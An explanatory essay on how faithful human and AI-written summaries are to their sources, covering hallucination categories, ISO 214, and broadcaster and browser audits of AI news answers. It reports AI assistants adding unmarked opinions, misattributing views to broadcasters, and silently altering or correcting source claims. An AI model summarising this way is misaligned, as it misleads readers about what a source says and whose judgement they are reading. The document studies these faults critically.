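# Opinion and parody in summaries: how faithful human and machine summaries are to their sources

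## What it means for a summary to be faithful

A summary is a short text that reports what a longer text, or a set of texts, contains. Summaries appear at the top of scientific papers, under news headlines, in library catalogues and in the answers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Most people read a summary to avoid reading the original, so they can't easily notice where the two differ. Some differences are simple mistakes, such as a wrong date, but others are stranger. A summary of a parliamentary debate may criticise a politician or add a joke, and a summary of a parody (a comic imitation, for instance of a news story) may report its events as though they had happened. Both people and machines write summaries with these faults.

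A summary's source is the text it claims to report. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as "a reductive transformation of source text to summary text" that selects or generalises what is important in the source. An extractive summary copies sentences from the source. An abstractive summary puts the content into new words, which usually makes it easier to read but leaves much more room for error. Professional abstractors, journalists and large language models, the text-producing programs behind AI assistants, all write abstractive summaries. Abstractive summaries written by volunteers, forum users or paid online workers are called crowdsourced summaries.

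### Faithfulness and accuracy

A summary is faithful if everything it says is either stated in its source or follows from it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that needs no technical training. The reader puts "according to the source" in front of a sentence from the summary and asks whether an ordinary hearer would agree. The test is based on entailment. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people rate faithfulness, uses stricter wording. The source must directly support or "trivially" entail every factual claim, and an evaluator in doubt should mark the sentence unfaithful.

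A summary is factually accurate if what it says is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't test for this. They take the source as given and leave it to another procedure to judge whether the source is trustworthy.

A summary can be faithful, accurate, both or neither. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes several programs' summaries of one BBC article, which illustrate three of these cases. The article reports that Zac Goldsmith, a British MP, had won the Conservative party's vote to choose a candidate for mayor of London. The summary "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" is both faithful and accurate. A summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" becomes mayor is neither. Another correctly places the election in 2016, but the article never gives the year, so on a strict reading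 that detail is unfaithful.

A summary that is faithful but inaccurate usually has a source that is wrong or out of date. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union compiled from journalists' checks of AI answers, includes an example. A journalist asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does, and Copilot replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. It correctly cited a 2023 article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but Sweden had joined in 2024 and the alliance had 32 members.

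A summary can also be accurate but unfaithful if it corrects the source without telling the reader. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that "water has a smell" and a summary stating that "water is odorless", which is true but misreports the passage. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models do this, using 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. In one version the claim agreed with what the models had learned, and in the other it conflicted. The study subtracted the percentage of faithful summaries for the conflicting versions from the percentage for the agreeing ones, so a model that reports whatever it reads would have a gap of zero. Every model with safety training had a gap above zero, and with a plain request the gaps ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage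 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, and summarised only about two in three of the conflicting documents faithfully. Across the models, some unfaithful summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims", some inserted words such as "debunked", and some reported the opposite of what the document said.

A summariser can correct a dangerous health claim and stay faithful, as long as the reader can see where the report of the source ends and the correction begins. Zahraei and colleagues accept a faithful summary with a separate, explicit disclaimer, but they count changing the claim without telling the reader as a failure.

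### Distorting the source and adding to it

Researchers often call unsupported content in machine-written text "hallucination", which Maynez and colleagues divided into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent the source by wrongly combining names and events taken from it, while extrinsic hallucinations add information that isn't in the source. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with an article reporting that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the FDA rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination. A claim that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic, because the article doesn't mention such trials and a reader couldn't tell from it whether the claim was true.

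Studies define intrinsic and extrinsic content differently. The survey equates intrinsic content with contradiction. Maynez and colleagues define it more broadly. They class one program's description of Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic because its parts come from the article, even though the article neither confirms nor denies it. Bao and colleagues define extrinsic content more narrowly, as content that is both unsupported and untrue, and they label true additions "benign". A percentage of "extrinsic hallucinations" from one study may therefore not be comparable with the percentage from another.

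In the original sense, neither kind has to be false. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" adds a correct connection that the article doesn't make.

A more serious limitation for opinion is that researchers developed these categories with facts in mind. The evaluator's instructions in *Averaging Bias* state that "only factual content matters". *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labels sentences without factual content "No-Fact" and excludes them when scoring systems that detect unfaithful sentences. That makes sense for the paper's example, "Would you like to learn more?", but a sneer may not have much factual content either, and a procedure that checks only facts could fail to flag it.

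### ISO 214 and the critical abstract

Librarians have an older rule against sneering in a summary. It comes from *Documentation* (1976), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard better known as ISO 214, which defines an abstract as a shortened, accurate representation of a document's contents "without added interpretation or criticism". The rule applies to anyone who writes an abstract, including the document's own author. ISO 214 reserves the word "summary" for a restatement of findings inside the document, usually at its end, so what most people now call a summary is an abstract in its terms. ISO reviewed the standard in 2020 and left it in force, and another review was under way in October 2025.

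The rule covers only what is "added", so a faithful summary may have to report criticism that the source contains. Sparck Jones discusses a service that condenses book reviews for librarians deciding what to buy. She argues that the condensed reviews should convey the reviewer's attitude to the book, and that one that left it out would be of little use to a buyer.

A footnote in ISO 214 allows for a different kind of text, the critical review, whose writer "is expected to include suitable criticism and interpretation". Librarians also call this a critical abstract. *Critical Abstracts* (Juhasz and Amminger, 1966) describes how one periodical, *Applied Mechanics Reviews*, produced them. Its editors matched about 8,000 papers a year with some 1,500 specialists, who condensed each paper and were supposed to point out what was outstanding in it and what was wrong. Not all of the specialists did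 so, and when the editors began to grade the published reviews, their scale ran from "noncritical" to "critical with irrelevant comments". The editors also cut "quite a few" offensive remarks, and had come to prefer the word "evaluative" because some people took "critical" to mean only finding fault. *Chemical Abstracts*, the oldest and largest service of the kind, continued to publish non-critical abstracts.

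A critical abstract can be faithful even though it adds judgments that its source does not contain, because faithfulness concerns what a summary presents as a report of the source. Readers of a reviewing journal expect verdicts, and the reviewer signs them, so nobody takes them for the original author's. Juhasz and Amminger show two formats, one with the evaluation after the abstract and one with the two merged. But in the merged format, a reader who sees the word "inadequate" may have to guess whether the author or the reviewer chose it. ISO 214 rules out putting the reporter's own opinions, unannounced, in a text offered as a plain report.

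### Six summaries of one article

An invented news article shows how the definitions work on actual sentences. According to the article, the transport minister told parliament that a new rail line will open in March 2028, two years late, because of tunnelling problems, and the opposition called the delay "a disgrace". Suppose too that parliament approved the line in 2019. That is true in this imaginary country, but the article does not mention it. Here are six sentences that a summary might contain:

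1. The minister told parliament that the line will open in March 2028, two years late, because of tunnelling problems.
2. The minister told parliament that the line will open in March 2029.
3. The minister told parliament that the line, which parliament approved in 2019, will open in March 2028.
4. The minister made feeble excuses for the delay.
5. The delay is a disgrace.
6. The minister told parliament that the line will open shortly after the end of the universe.

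Sentence 1 is faithful because the article supports every part of it. It leaves out the opposition, so it would be lopsided as the whole summary. If the first train runs in 2031, the minister will have been wrong, but the sentence will still be faithful because it correctly reports what the article contains.

The wrong date in sentence 2 is the simplest kind of intrinsic content, because it contradicts the article. It is also inaccurate, because the minister gave no such date. The approval in 2019 is extrinsic and true, so sentence 3 is accurate but fails the strict test of faithfulness. Whether it should fail is one of the hard cases discussed below.

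The summary's phrase "feeble excuses" breaks the rule in ISO 214. In the article, the minister gives a reason for the delay. "Excuses" implies that the reason is an evasion, and "feeble" that it is a weak one, but the article makes neither judgement. These value judgements are extrinsic content. A checker looking only for facts might confirm that there was a delay and that the minister explained it, and so accept the summary as faithful.

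"The delay is a disgrace" is a different kind of error, because the judgement is in the article but the summary has dropped its attribution to the opposition. The sentence fails the "according to" test, since the article reports only that the opposition called the delay a disgrace. It therefore distorts the source and counts as intrinsic. AI assistants make the same mistake with real politicians. In another case from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, Copilot stated as a fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview in which the politician Alexandr Vondra gave this as his opinion.

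Not everyone would mark the dropped attribution as an error. Ding and colleagues told their annotators to treat quotations with a clear source as reliable, so a summary may state their contents with confidence, and only anonymous claims have to keep their uncertainty. They took this convention from academic papers, where it works reasonably well because a cited result is normally offered as a finding. It works badly in politics because, taken literally, it would allow a summary to present the view of any party named in the article as fact. It even causes a small problem with the opening date, since "the line will open in March 2028" turns a minister's forecast into a fact.

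Taken literally, the joke in sentence 6 gives another wrong date, off by a wide margin. Hardly anyone will take it literally. Readers will instead gather that the line will never open, or that the minister's promises are worthless, and the article contains no such criticism. So the joke breaks the definition of faithfulness because it contradicts the source, and it breaks ISO 214 because it implies criticism that the source doesn't make. A program that flagged only the date would be right to flag the joke but would miss the implied criticism.

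### Two hard cases: inference and background

Suppose a summary says the line was originally due to open in 2026. The article never mentions 2026, but it describes March 2028 as two years late, so the earlier date follows and the sentence is faithful. Real summaries often contain such inferences. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a program that correctly wrote of "three" fugitives when the number appeared nowhere in the source. Ding and colleagues separate sentences that the source supports explicitly from those it supports only by implication. Of the 2,044 machine-written summary sentences they labelled, 61% had explicit support and 13% had implicit support. Banning all inference would therefore wrongly reject about one sentence in eight.

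Inference becomes harder to judge when one of its premises comes from outside the source. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a text that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To conclude that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a reader must add the times and know that those three films make up the trilogy. Ding and colleagues found a real case in an article on the golfer Jack Nicklaus, which mentions that he first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary credited him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Readers who follow golf will know that the jacket goes to the Masters winner, but others will need to look it up. Such cases make the "according to" test harder to apply, because it relies on an "ordinary hearer" and hearers differ in what they know.

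Ding and colleagues define a separate class, "Out-Dependent", for such sentences. A summary sentence is supported if the source entails it, and contradicts the source if the source entails its negation. It is Out-Dependent if the source entails it only when combined with general knowledge from outside the source. It is fabricated if even the two together do not entail it and nothing in the source contradicts it. Knowledge of the language does not count as outside knowledge, so a summariser may use synonyms freely.

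An inference can also depend on an outside premise that is a value assumption rather than a fact. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) distinguishes these inferences from those that depend on common sense. For example, "The rail project has been mismanaged" depends on the assumption that well-managed projects do not run two years late. Someone could accept every word of the article and still think the managers did well in difficult rock. The article therefore does not entail the sentence, which adds an opinion even though it looks like a deduction.

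Specialists disagree about the remaining case, a true background fact that is not in the source, such as parliament's approval of the line in 2019. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) defend such additions in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. In their example, an article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and a program's summary gives his full name and his title, President of the European Commission, which many readers would find helpful. Maynez and colleagues noted that the field had reached "no consensus", but they also favoured tolerating additions that are true and improve the summary. Sparck Jones had reached a similar position for a different reason. What a summary should contain depends on who will use it and for what, and its readers may know less than the source's intended readers, so she concluded that her own definition had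 to stretch to information not in the original.

The first argument against additions is that they are often false. When Maynez and colleagues had people check the summaries that contained unsupported content, over 90% of the extrinsic additions were erroneous. Cao and colleagues, working with summaries of articles from the same BBC collection, found a much lower error rate. Of the names, dates and numbers that a program had added, 441 were true and 421 were not. The studies tested different programs, all now long out of date, and used different methods. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as factual only if all three annotators judged it true as a whole, while Cao and colleagues judged one item at a time. Still, even at the lower rate, an addition had about an even chance of misinforming the reader, who would find nothing in the source to reveal the error.

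The answer to this question greatly affects reported error rates. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, about 6% of the sentences that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote were fabricated or contradicted the source. Another 16% were in the uncertain classes, which consist mostly of Out-Dependent sentences. Counting those as unfaithful more than triples the model's error rate. Bao and colleagues, who chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed, found that 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained clearly unwanted content, which put it fourth of ten models. When they included questionable and benign additions, the figure rose to 84% and the model dropped to seventh. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their annotators scored 0.75 for the clear cases, but only 0.58 when they also had to sort out the questionable ones.

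It is best to define faithfulness strictly without treating every unfaithful addition as a serious fault. Even a true addition is unfaithful, because the reader will credit it to a source that does not contain it, and will not find it there if anyone challenges it. It may still be useful, and it is not as bad as a false one. A summariser who wants to mention the 2019 vote can use the same remedy as the reviewers at *Applied Mechanics Reviews* and show the reader that it comes from somewhere else: "Parliamentary records show that the line won approval in 2019."

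## What counts as added opinion

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists check AI assistants' answers about the news for faults including "editorialization". The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) defines this as adding wording that is not in the cited source and that implies "a point of view or value judgement".

A summary adds opinion only if it makes a judgement that is missing from the source. A new word alone doesn't count, because a summariser may use synonyms. The definition also covers implied judgements, so a sneer or a compliment in a single adjective counts as much as an explicit judgement.

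The journalists used a narrower definition. Their questionnaire asked whether an answer that used their organisation's news introduced "editorialization or opinions attributed to your organization". An opinion credited to a rival outlet would not count. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* has a third definition, in which the assistant introduces opinions in its own voice "in a way that is misleading or non-transparent". Under that wording, an opinion that the assistant openly presents as its own is not a fault. It is clearer to call any judgement that is not in the source an added opinion, and to ask separately whether the summary marks it as the summariser's own.

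### "Simplistic, even flawed"

One of the questions was how President Trump had calculated his 2025 tariffs. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that Trump "often used simplistic, even flawed, methods" instead of traditional economic analysis. ChatGPT attributed this to RTBF, but RTBF's evaluator, quoted by the EBU, noted that RTBF had not used the words "simplistic" or "flawed".

The evaluator described "simplistic" as an opinion. "Flawed" is a little less clear, because it could report a finding if an economist had shown that a formula gives wrong results by some agreed standard. ChatGPT cited no standard or economist, so "flawed" is just another negative judgment.

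Perplexity told the German broadcaster ZDF that Trump had used "his own, politically motivated formula", a description that appears in neither of the two ZDF sources it cited. The phrase attributes a motive rather than giving a rating, but it still expresses a point of view. Politicians set all tariffs, so calling the formula politically motivated is informative only if it suggests that politics had displaced a better basis, such as economics.

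Praise also counts as added opinion. ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps in the fight against climate change" in an answer for the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO. The broadcasters objected that "positive" depends on the reader's values, since one person may welcome a measure that another finds inadequate or harmful. Recommendations count as well. Gemini told the German broadcaster ARD that "it is crucial to limit the rise in global temperatures", and credited ARD's news programme *Tagesschau* without linking to any particular item. Most readers may well agree with the sentence, but their agreement is no reason to attribute it to *Tagesschau*.

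ARD's evaluator also objected to a sentence in which Gemini wrote that slowing climate change requires a rapid cut in emissions to zero. The sentence seems wrongly classified as opinion. Apart from the word "drastic", it contains no value judgement, only a claim about what would slow climate change, which scientists can check. That claim is overstated, because a smaller cut would also slow the warming, and it may have a sourcing problem too.

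### Related faults

Sometimes a summary presents a judgement from the source as fact, as Copilot did with Alexandr Vondra's praise of NATO. Czech Radio's evaluator complained that Copilot "takes quotes from the interviewee and transforms them into facts". Because Copilot left out Vondra, readers couldn't take into account that a politician was speaking. Its sentence went on to describe membership as "considered an effective defense", which hints at an opinion but leaves out whose it is. An editor could fix this by restoring Vondra's name, but adding a name wouldn't fix "simplistic", because nobody in the source held that view.

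A summary can also attribute an opinion to the wrong person. The Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, was a dictator. In Gemini's reply, "critics, including SVT and other news sources" argued that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions. SVT called this "deeply troubling", because it had not criticised Orbán. The reply correctly presented the view as an opinion and was wrong only about who held it. The closing summary was worse, because it also presented an opinion as fact by writing that "many commentators, including SVT, point out" that Orbán is dismantling liberal democracy. The link for that claim leads to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank.

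In other cases the assistant credited an expert's view to the broadcaster that had reported it. Copilot attributed a claim about climate change and forest fires to ZDF, when it came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the economist Tom Simonts's remark that there would have been no AI revolution without the chip maker Nvidia. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) checked 880 sentences from AI news summaries by hand in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, and found that attribution errors made up the largest share of the inaccuracies. Many of these errors arose when a summary merged two speakers, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y".

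The EBU questionnaire does not distinguish this fault from added opinion. A view that SVT never expressed appears under its name, which fits the question's wording, "opinions attributed to your organization". A count based on that question may therefore include both.

Slant is harder to see when it comes from what a summary leaves out, because every sentence in the summary can be correct. When Czech Radio asked Copilot what China exports, Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but gave only one of them. ChatGPT told VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's answer contains no loaded words, but it gives the impression that the share was about 11%, where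 the source supports 86%.

Researchers who study framing, the slant a text gets from wording, emphasis and selection, often count loaded words and selective emphasis together. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compare two summaries of a BBC article. The BBC's summary says that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A program's summary begins "South Africa has been hit by a growing scandal". Both can fit the facts, as Pastorino and Moosavi note, but "scandal" is a judgement. It would be an added opinion if the article contained no such judgement, but the comparison doesn't show whether it did, because it covers only the two summaries.

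A summary of an opinionated text should convey that the text has opinions, so removing a judgement is also a form of slant. Xia and colleagues looked at how AI tools built into web browsers summarised articles favourable to the Republican party. Perplexity's browser, Comet, reported that one article "argues that blaming Trump" for something is misleading. Microsoft's Edge reported that the same article "discusses whether Trump is responsible", then gave a milder version of the argument. Edge added no opinion, but it made an article with a firm position sound more like an inquiry. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found signs of a similar effect in summaries of product reviews, where models tended to play down praise.

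### The argument against unmarked judgements

Suppose that the tariff formula really was simplistic. ChatGPT's sentence would still be objectionable, for the following reasons:

1. Readers take a summary as a report of its source.
2. If nothing marks whose judgement a sentence expresses, they cannot tell whether it is the source's or the summariser's.
3. So they credit it to the source.
4. The source did not make the judgement, so they now believe something false about the source.

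The first premise is safe to assume for a text that calls itself a summary, but less so for a chatbot's answer, which may combine several sources with general knowledge. In the EBU study, however, the journalists had told each assistant to use their own organisation's news where possible, so a reader would have had good reason to expect the answers to report that news.

SVT's evaluator supports the second premise. The evaluator wrote that Gemini's answer about Orbán mixed opinions, facts and analysis into "a mishmash" that an average reader could hardly untangle. Readers could in principle compare an answer with its sources, but the journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The study did not test ordinary readers, so this evidence shows only what professionals expect of them.

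The weakest step is from the second premise to the third. Readers who can't tell whose judgement it is might attribute it to the assistant, distrust the sentence, or accept it as plain fact. NOS and NPO wrote only that the reader "may" attribute the word "positive" to NOS. Still, readers who expect a report would naturally attribute the judgement to the source, especially when the sentence cites it, as ChatGPT's cited RTBF. They are less certain to do so with an answer that ChatGPT gave to Radio France. It ended by calling the figures behind the tariffs "exaggerated" and cited nobody, although nearly everything else in the answer came from Radio France. Only readers who attribute such a verdict to the assistant are right, and only by luck. Those who accept it as plain fact are no better off than those who attribute it to the source, because they don't know who reached it or why.

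Public broadcasters have a particular reason to object to added opinion, because they depend on a reputation for impartiality. But a summary that made a partisan magazine sound harsher than it was would also misreport it.

The toolkit addresses the second premise. Under its guidance, assistants should clearly mark any editorialising and separate what they take from other people from what they state in their own voice. ChatGPT could have reported RTBF's account of the calculation and then added, "The method seems simplistic to me, though RTBF does not call it that." A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes would not be enough, because readers still wouldn't know who is responsible for each sentence. Elsewhere, the toolkit says assistants should avoid any editorialising that could undermine trust in an organisation they cite. That sounds stricter, but an opinion that is plainly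 the assistant's own would be unlikely to undermine that trust.

### Objections

Summarising already requires someone to judge what matters, so forbidding an added adjective may seem arbitrary. Human summaries aren't free of slant either. Pastorino and Moosavi estimate that about 53% of the BBC's own one-sentence summaries of political news are framed, as are 31% of those on health and science. Sometimes there is no neutral word to use. Poynter (2015), an American journalism institute, published the example of a writer who rejects both "illegal alien" and "undocumented worker" in favour of "illegal immigrant", and who can expect attacks from the right for political correctness and from the left for insensitivity.

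This is a good objection to requiring summaries to be neutral, but faithfulness is a different requirement. A summariser can follow the source's emphasis, and a reader who has the source can check this. If half of an article is a rebuttal, the rebuttal should get a fair share of the summary. Where every available term offends someone, the summariser can use the source's term and attribute it. The word "simplistic" had no basis in RTBF's reporting. The objection does expose a limit of the toolkit's remedy, however. Labelling an assistant's views doesn't show readers what it left out, so a summary with no added opinion may still be unfair.

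A second objection is that a summary which repeats a falsehood without comment misleads its readers. For example, when Radio-Canada asked Copilot about the tariffs, it replied that the United States was charging tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners, and that the calculation took account of subsidies, taxes and regulations. Radio-Canada's evaluator noted that this was the White House's explanation, and that several economists had refuted it. *Measuring Falseness in News Articles based on Concealment and Overstatement* (2024) argues that a falsehood is more dangerous when journalists repeat it than when it circulates as a rumour on social networks, because readers trust journalism more and examine it less closely. A falsehood in a fluent summary with a broadcaster's name on it could be more dangerous for the same reason.

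Copilot could have begun with "according to the White House". That would have been faithful, but readers would still have been given only one explanation, and a bad one. So there is a real case for correcting it, though not silently. In the sample that Xia and colleagues checked, 19 sentences contradicted their articles, and one of them corrected an error in the article. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives a language model instructions for scoring summaries. Under these, a summary gets the top mark for faithfulness if either the source or credible outside references support every claim, so a summary that silently corrects its source could still get the top mark.

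As with a dangerous health claim, the summary can attribute the explanation to the White House and then add, separately, that several economists have refuted it. The addition needn't be an opinion, since the economists' findings are on record and have their own sources. In this case the toolkit's approach answers the objection, as long as the correction is accurate.

Some readers ask for an assessment. The EBU took its main questions from real searches, including "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "Should I worry about the bird flu?" Even a faithful report of other people's statements doesn't fully answer these. It seems fair to give a judgement to someone who has asked for one, and at least one evaluator appears to have agreed. When Copilot described the spread of bird flu among mammals as "worrying", RTBF's evaluator complained less about the opinion than about the answer's failure to explain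 how the virus spreads or whether it could reach humans.

But a reader who asks for a verdict hasn't asked to have it credited to SVT. Gemini could have set out what Orbán's critics and defenders argue and then given its own view as its own. Marking deals with most of this objection too, but assistants may still adopt the assumptions in a question. When Radio-Canada asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT agreed that he was, mainly against Canada and Mexico. Perplexity told VRT in Belgium that the main target was the European Union. The toolkit treats these examples as only suggestive, because the study was not designed to test leading questions. If the pattern is general, even an honest "in my view" could mislead, because readers would think the assessment was independent when it came partly from their own wording.

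### Borderline words

"Simplistic" is easy to classify, but words such as "failed", "falsely" and "controversial" are harder because each combines a fact with something more. It helps to check the factual part against the source first, then ask what else the word implies and whether the source implies it too.

"The bill failed" normally just reports a vote, but "The minister failed to apologise" means that the minister didn't apologise and implies that the minister owed parliament an apology. The invented article about the rail line includes the minister's explanation for the delay and doesn't mention an apology, but that doesn't prove there was none, so the factual claim is unsupported. The implication that the minister owed an apology is the summariser's opinion.

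"Falsely" adds a factual claim rather than a value judgement. "The minister falsely blamed tunnelling problems" means that the minister blamed them and that they were not the cause. An engineer could settle the second point. The sentence is faithful if the article shows that the explanation was wrong. If the summariser knows this from elsewhere, the correction belongs in a separate sentence with its own source. Some readers will also take "falsely" to mean that the minister lied, which would require evidence about what the minister knew.

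ChatGPT's closing summary for Radio France mentioned a "controversial calculation method". As a fact, "controversial" means only that people disagree, which is true of almost every political decision. The judgement lies mostly in the choice to mention the disagreement, and the word leaves out who objects and why. "Several economists disputed the calculation" is more informative, and a reader can check it. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* provides a third label for wording that makes it hard to tell whether a summary matches its source. "Controversial" might deserve that label if the article mentioned only mild complaints.

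A near-synonym can also change a source's judgement. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but according to the evaluator, the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". Lack of experience is close to a plain fact about a career, while lack of preparation is a criticism. ChatGPT's wording left out most of the source's opinion without adding a new one.

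Labels for people raise the same problem. News Literacy Matters' *What exactly is loaded language and how should journalists handle it* (2020) recommends that journalists describe what a person did and let readers draw their own conclusions. It reports that the BBC chose this approach for attacks such as the 2019 stabbing at London Bridge. It also suggests that journalists ask, among other questions, how a loaded word corresponds to what is happening "on the ground", whereas a summariser has to ask how the word corresponds to the source. If an article calls a man a terrorist and the summary calls him an attacker, the summary has softened the article, much as Edge did. Writing that the article calls him a terrorist is more faithful, because it keeps the word and shows who chose it.

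## How often AI news summaries add opinion

Two large studies of how AI products handle opinion in the news seem to disagree. In a 2025 study by the EBU and the BBC, journalists found a significant fault in 45% of the answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. Xia and colleagues examined three web browsers' summaries of news articles in early 2026. The articles supported about 83% of the summaries' sentences, and the summaries lost political slant much more often than they gained it.

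The two results are compatible because the broadcasters counted an answer as faulty if anything in it was seriously wrong, whereas Xia and colleagues counted sentences. Most of the faults in both studies had little to do with opinion. The rates for opinion alone are low and fairly close. The journalists found serious added opinion in 6% of the answers that used their organisations' news, and about 5% of politically neutral articles got a slanted summary.

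### The broadcasters' study

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. A team of 271 journalists rated the 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion and context, without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated a problem as "significant" if it materially affected the answer, for example an error that could mislead a reader, and as "some issues" if it was minor.

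Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Significant confusion of opinion with fact occurred in 6% of all answers. The journalists assessed added opinion only in the 2,221 answers that used their own organisation's news or claimed to, and found a significant case in 141 of them (6%). An answer can have both faults, so the two percentages can't be added together.

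The 6% counts only serious cases. According to the EBU's detailed results, another 305 answers had "some issues" with added opinion, which brings the total to 446, or one answer in five. A broadcaster worried about its reputation may care most about the serious cases, but the higher figure better measures how often assistants add a judgement of any kind.

Gemini had the highest rate of serious added opinion, at 11%, compared with 7% for Perplexity, 4% for ChatGPT and 3% for Copilot. Gemini was not necessarily the most opinionated, since it separated opinion from fact about as well as the others. But it often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. Evaluators found incorrect or unverifiable sourcing claims in 54% of its answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. An opinion in an answer that begins "according to CBC News" looks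 like CBC's opinion, so more of Gemini's opinions would have counted as faults under the study's definition.

The rates also varied widely between broadcasters. Serious added opinion ranged from 2% to 15% of answers, opinion presented as fact from 1% to 17%, and significant issues of any kind from 26% to 67%. Some of this variation is chance, because each set of ratings included only about 97 answers that used the broadcaster's news. If the true rate of added opinion were 6% everywhere, samples of that size would range from about 1% to 11%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 15%. The assistants may have handled some languages worse than others, or some journalists may have been stricter. The EBU gave the journalists shared instructions and examples, but did not publish how often two of them agreed about the same answer.

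The results also depend on the questions asked. 40% of the answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A more political set of questions would probably have produced more added opinion.

The journalists were judging the use of their own organisations' work. This is partly an advantage, since an RTBF journalist is well placed to notice that RTBF never called Trump's method "simplistic". It is also a conflict of interest, because broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. In its press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU also presses regulators to enforce existing laws on digital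 services and the integrity of information. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between them, but the journalists could still have rated all four too harshly. Project teams rechecked every issue the journalists had marked as significant, which should have removed some unfair ratings.

The assistants may have been improving. The BBC compared its own results with those of a smaller study it had run on the same four assistants in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that seriously confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Added opinion also fell, and the evaluators had the impression that fewer answers ended with an opinionated conclusion. But the first study used paid versions of three assistants, and the second probably included fewer fast-moving stories, so the comparison shows only the rough direction of change.

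### The browser audit

Xia and colleagues chose 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right, and took 1,000 political articles from each, dated January 2024 to June 2025. In February and March 2026, they summarised the articles with the built-in functions that ordinary readers use in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. All three browsers produced usable summaries for 13,777 articles, giving 41,331 summaries in total.

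A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then compared the summaries with the articles sentence by sentence. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. The researchers checked 880 of the model's labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

| Browser | Average share of sentences supported | Summaries with every sentence supported | Summaries with no ideological slant |
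|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 25.3% | 74.8% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 42.1% | 62.7% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 12.1% | 67.9% |

Comet had a lower average than Edge but many more flawless summaries, so its errors were concentrated in fewer summaries. Across the three browsers, 83% of sentences were supported, but only about a quarter of summaries had no unsupported sentences. Both figures describe the same results, although the first sounds much better.

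The researchers checked 880 sentences from 90 summaries and found 163 faulty. Of these, 51 had attribution errors, 37 went further than the article or spelled out something it only implied, and 27 used inaccurate wording. In one case of inaccurate wording, an article reported that Trump had made "few attempts" to reconcile with Nikki Haley, his former rival, and the summary reported that he had made none. Some of the faults were harmless, such as the 19 sentences that added true background, for instance that the Sensex and Nifty stock indexes are Indian, and the 19 that drew on other parts of the web page, such as the title of a video.

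Nine sentences, about 1% of the sample, contained invented claims. Each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained an invention. Because the sample is small, the true share of summaries with inventions could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. In one case, the article reported that Trump had declined to say when immigration raids would start or which cities they would target. The summary added that he had declined "due to security concerns", a reason the article neither gave nor implied.

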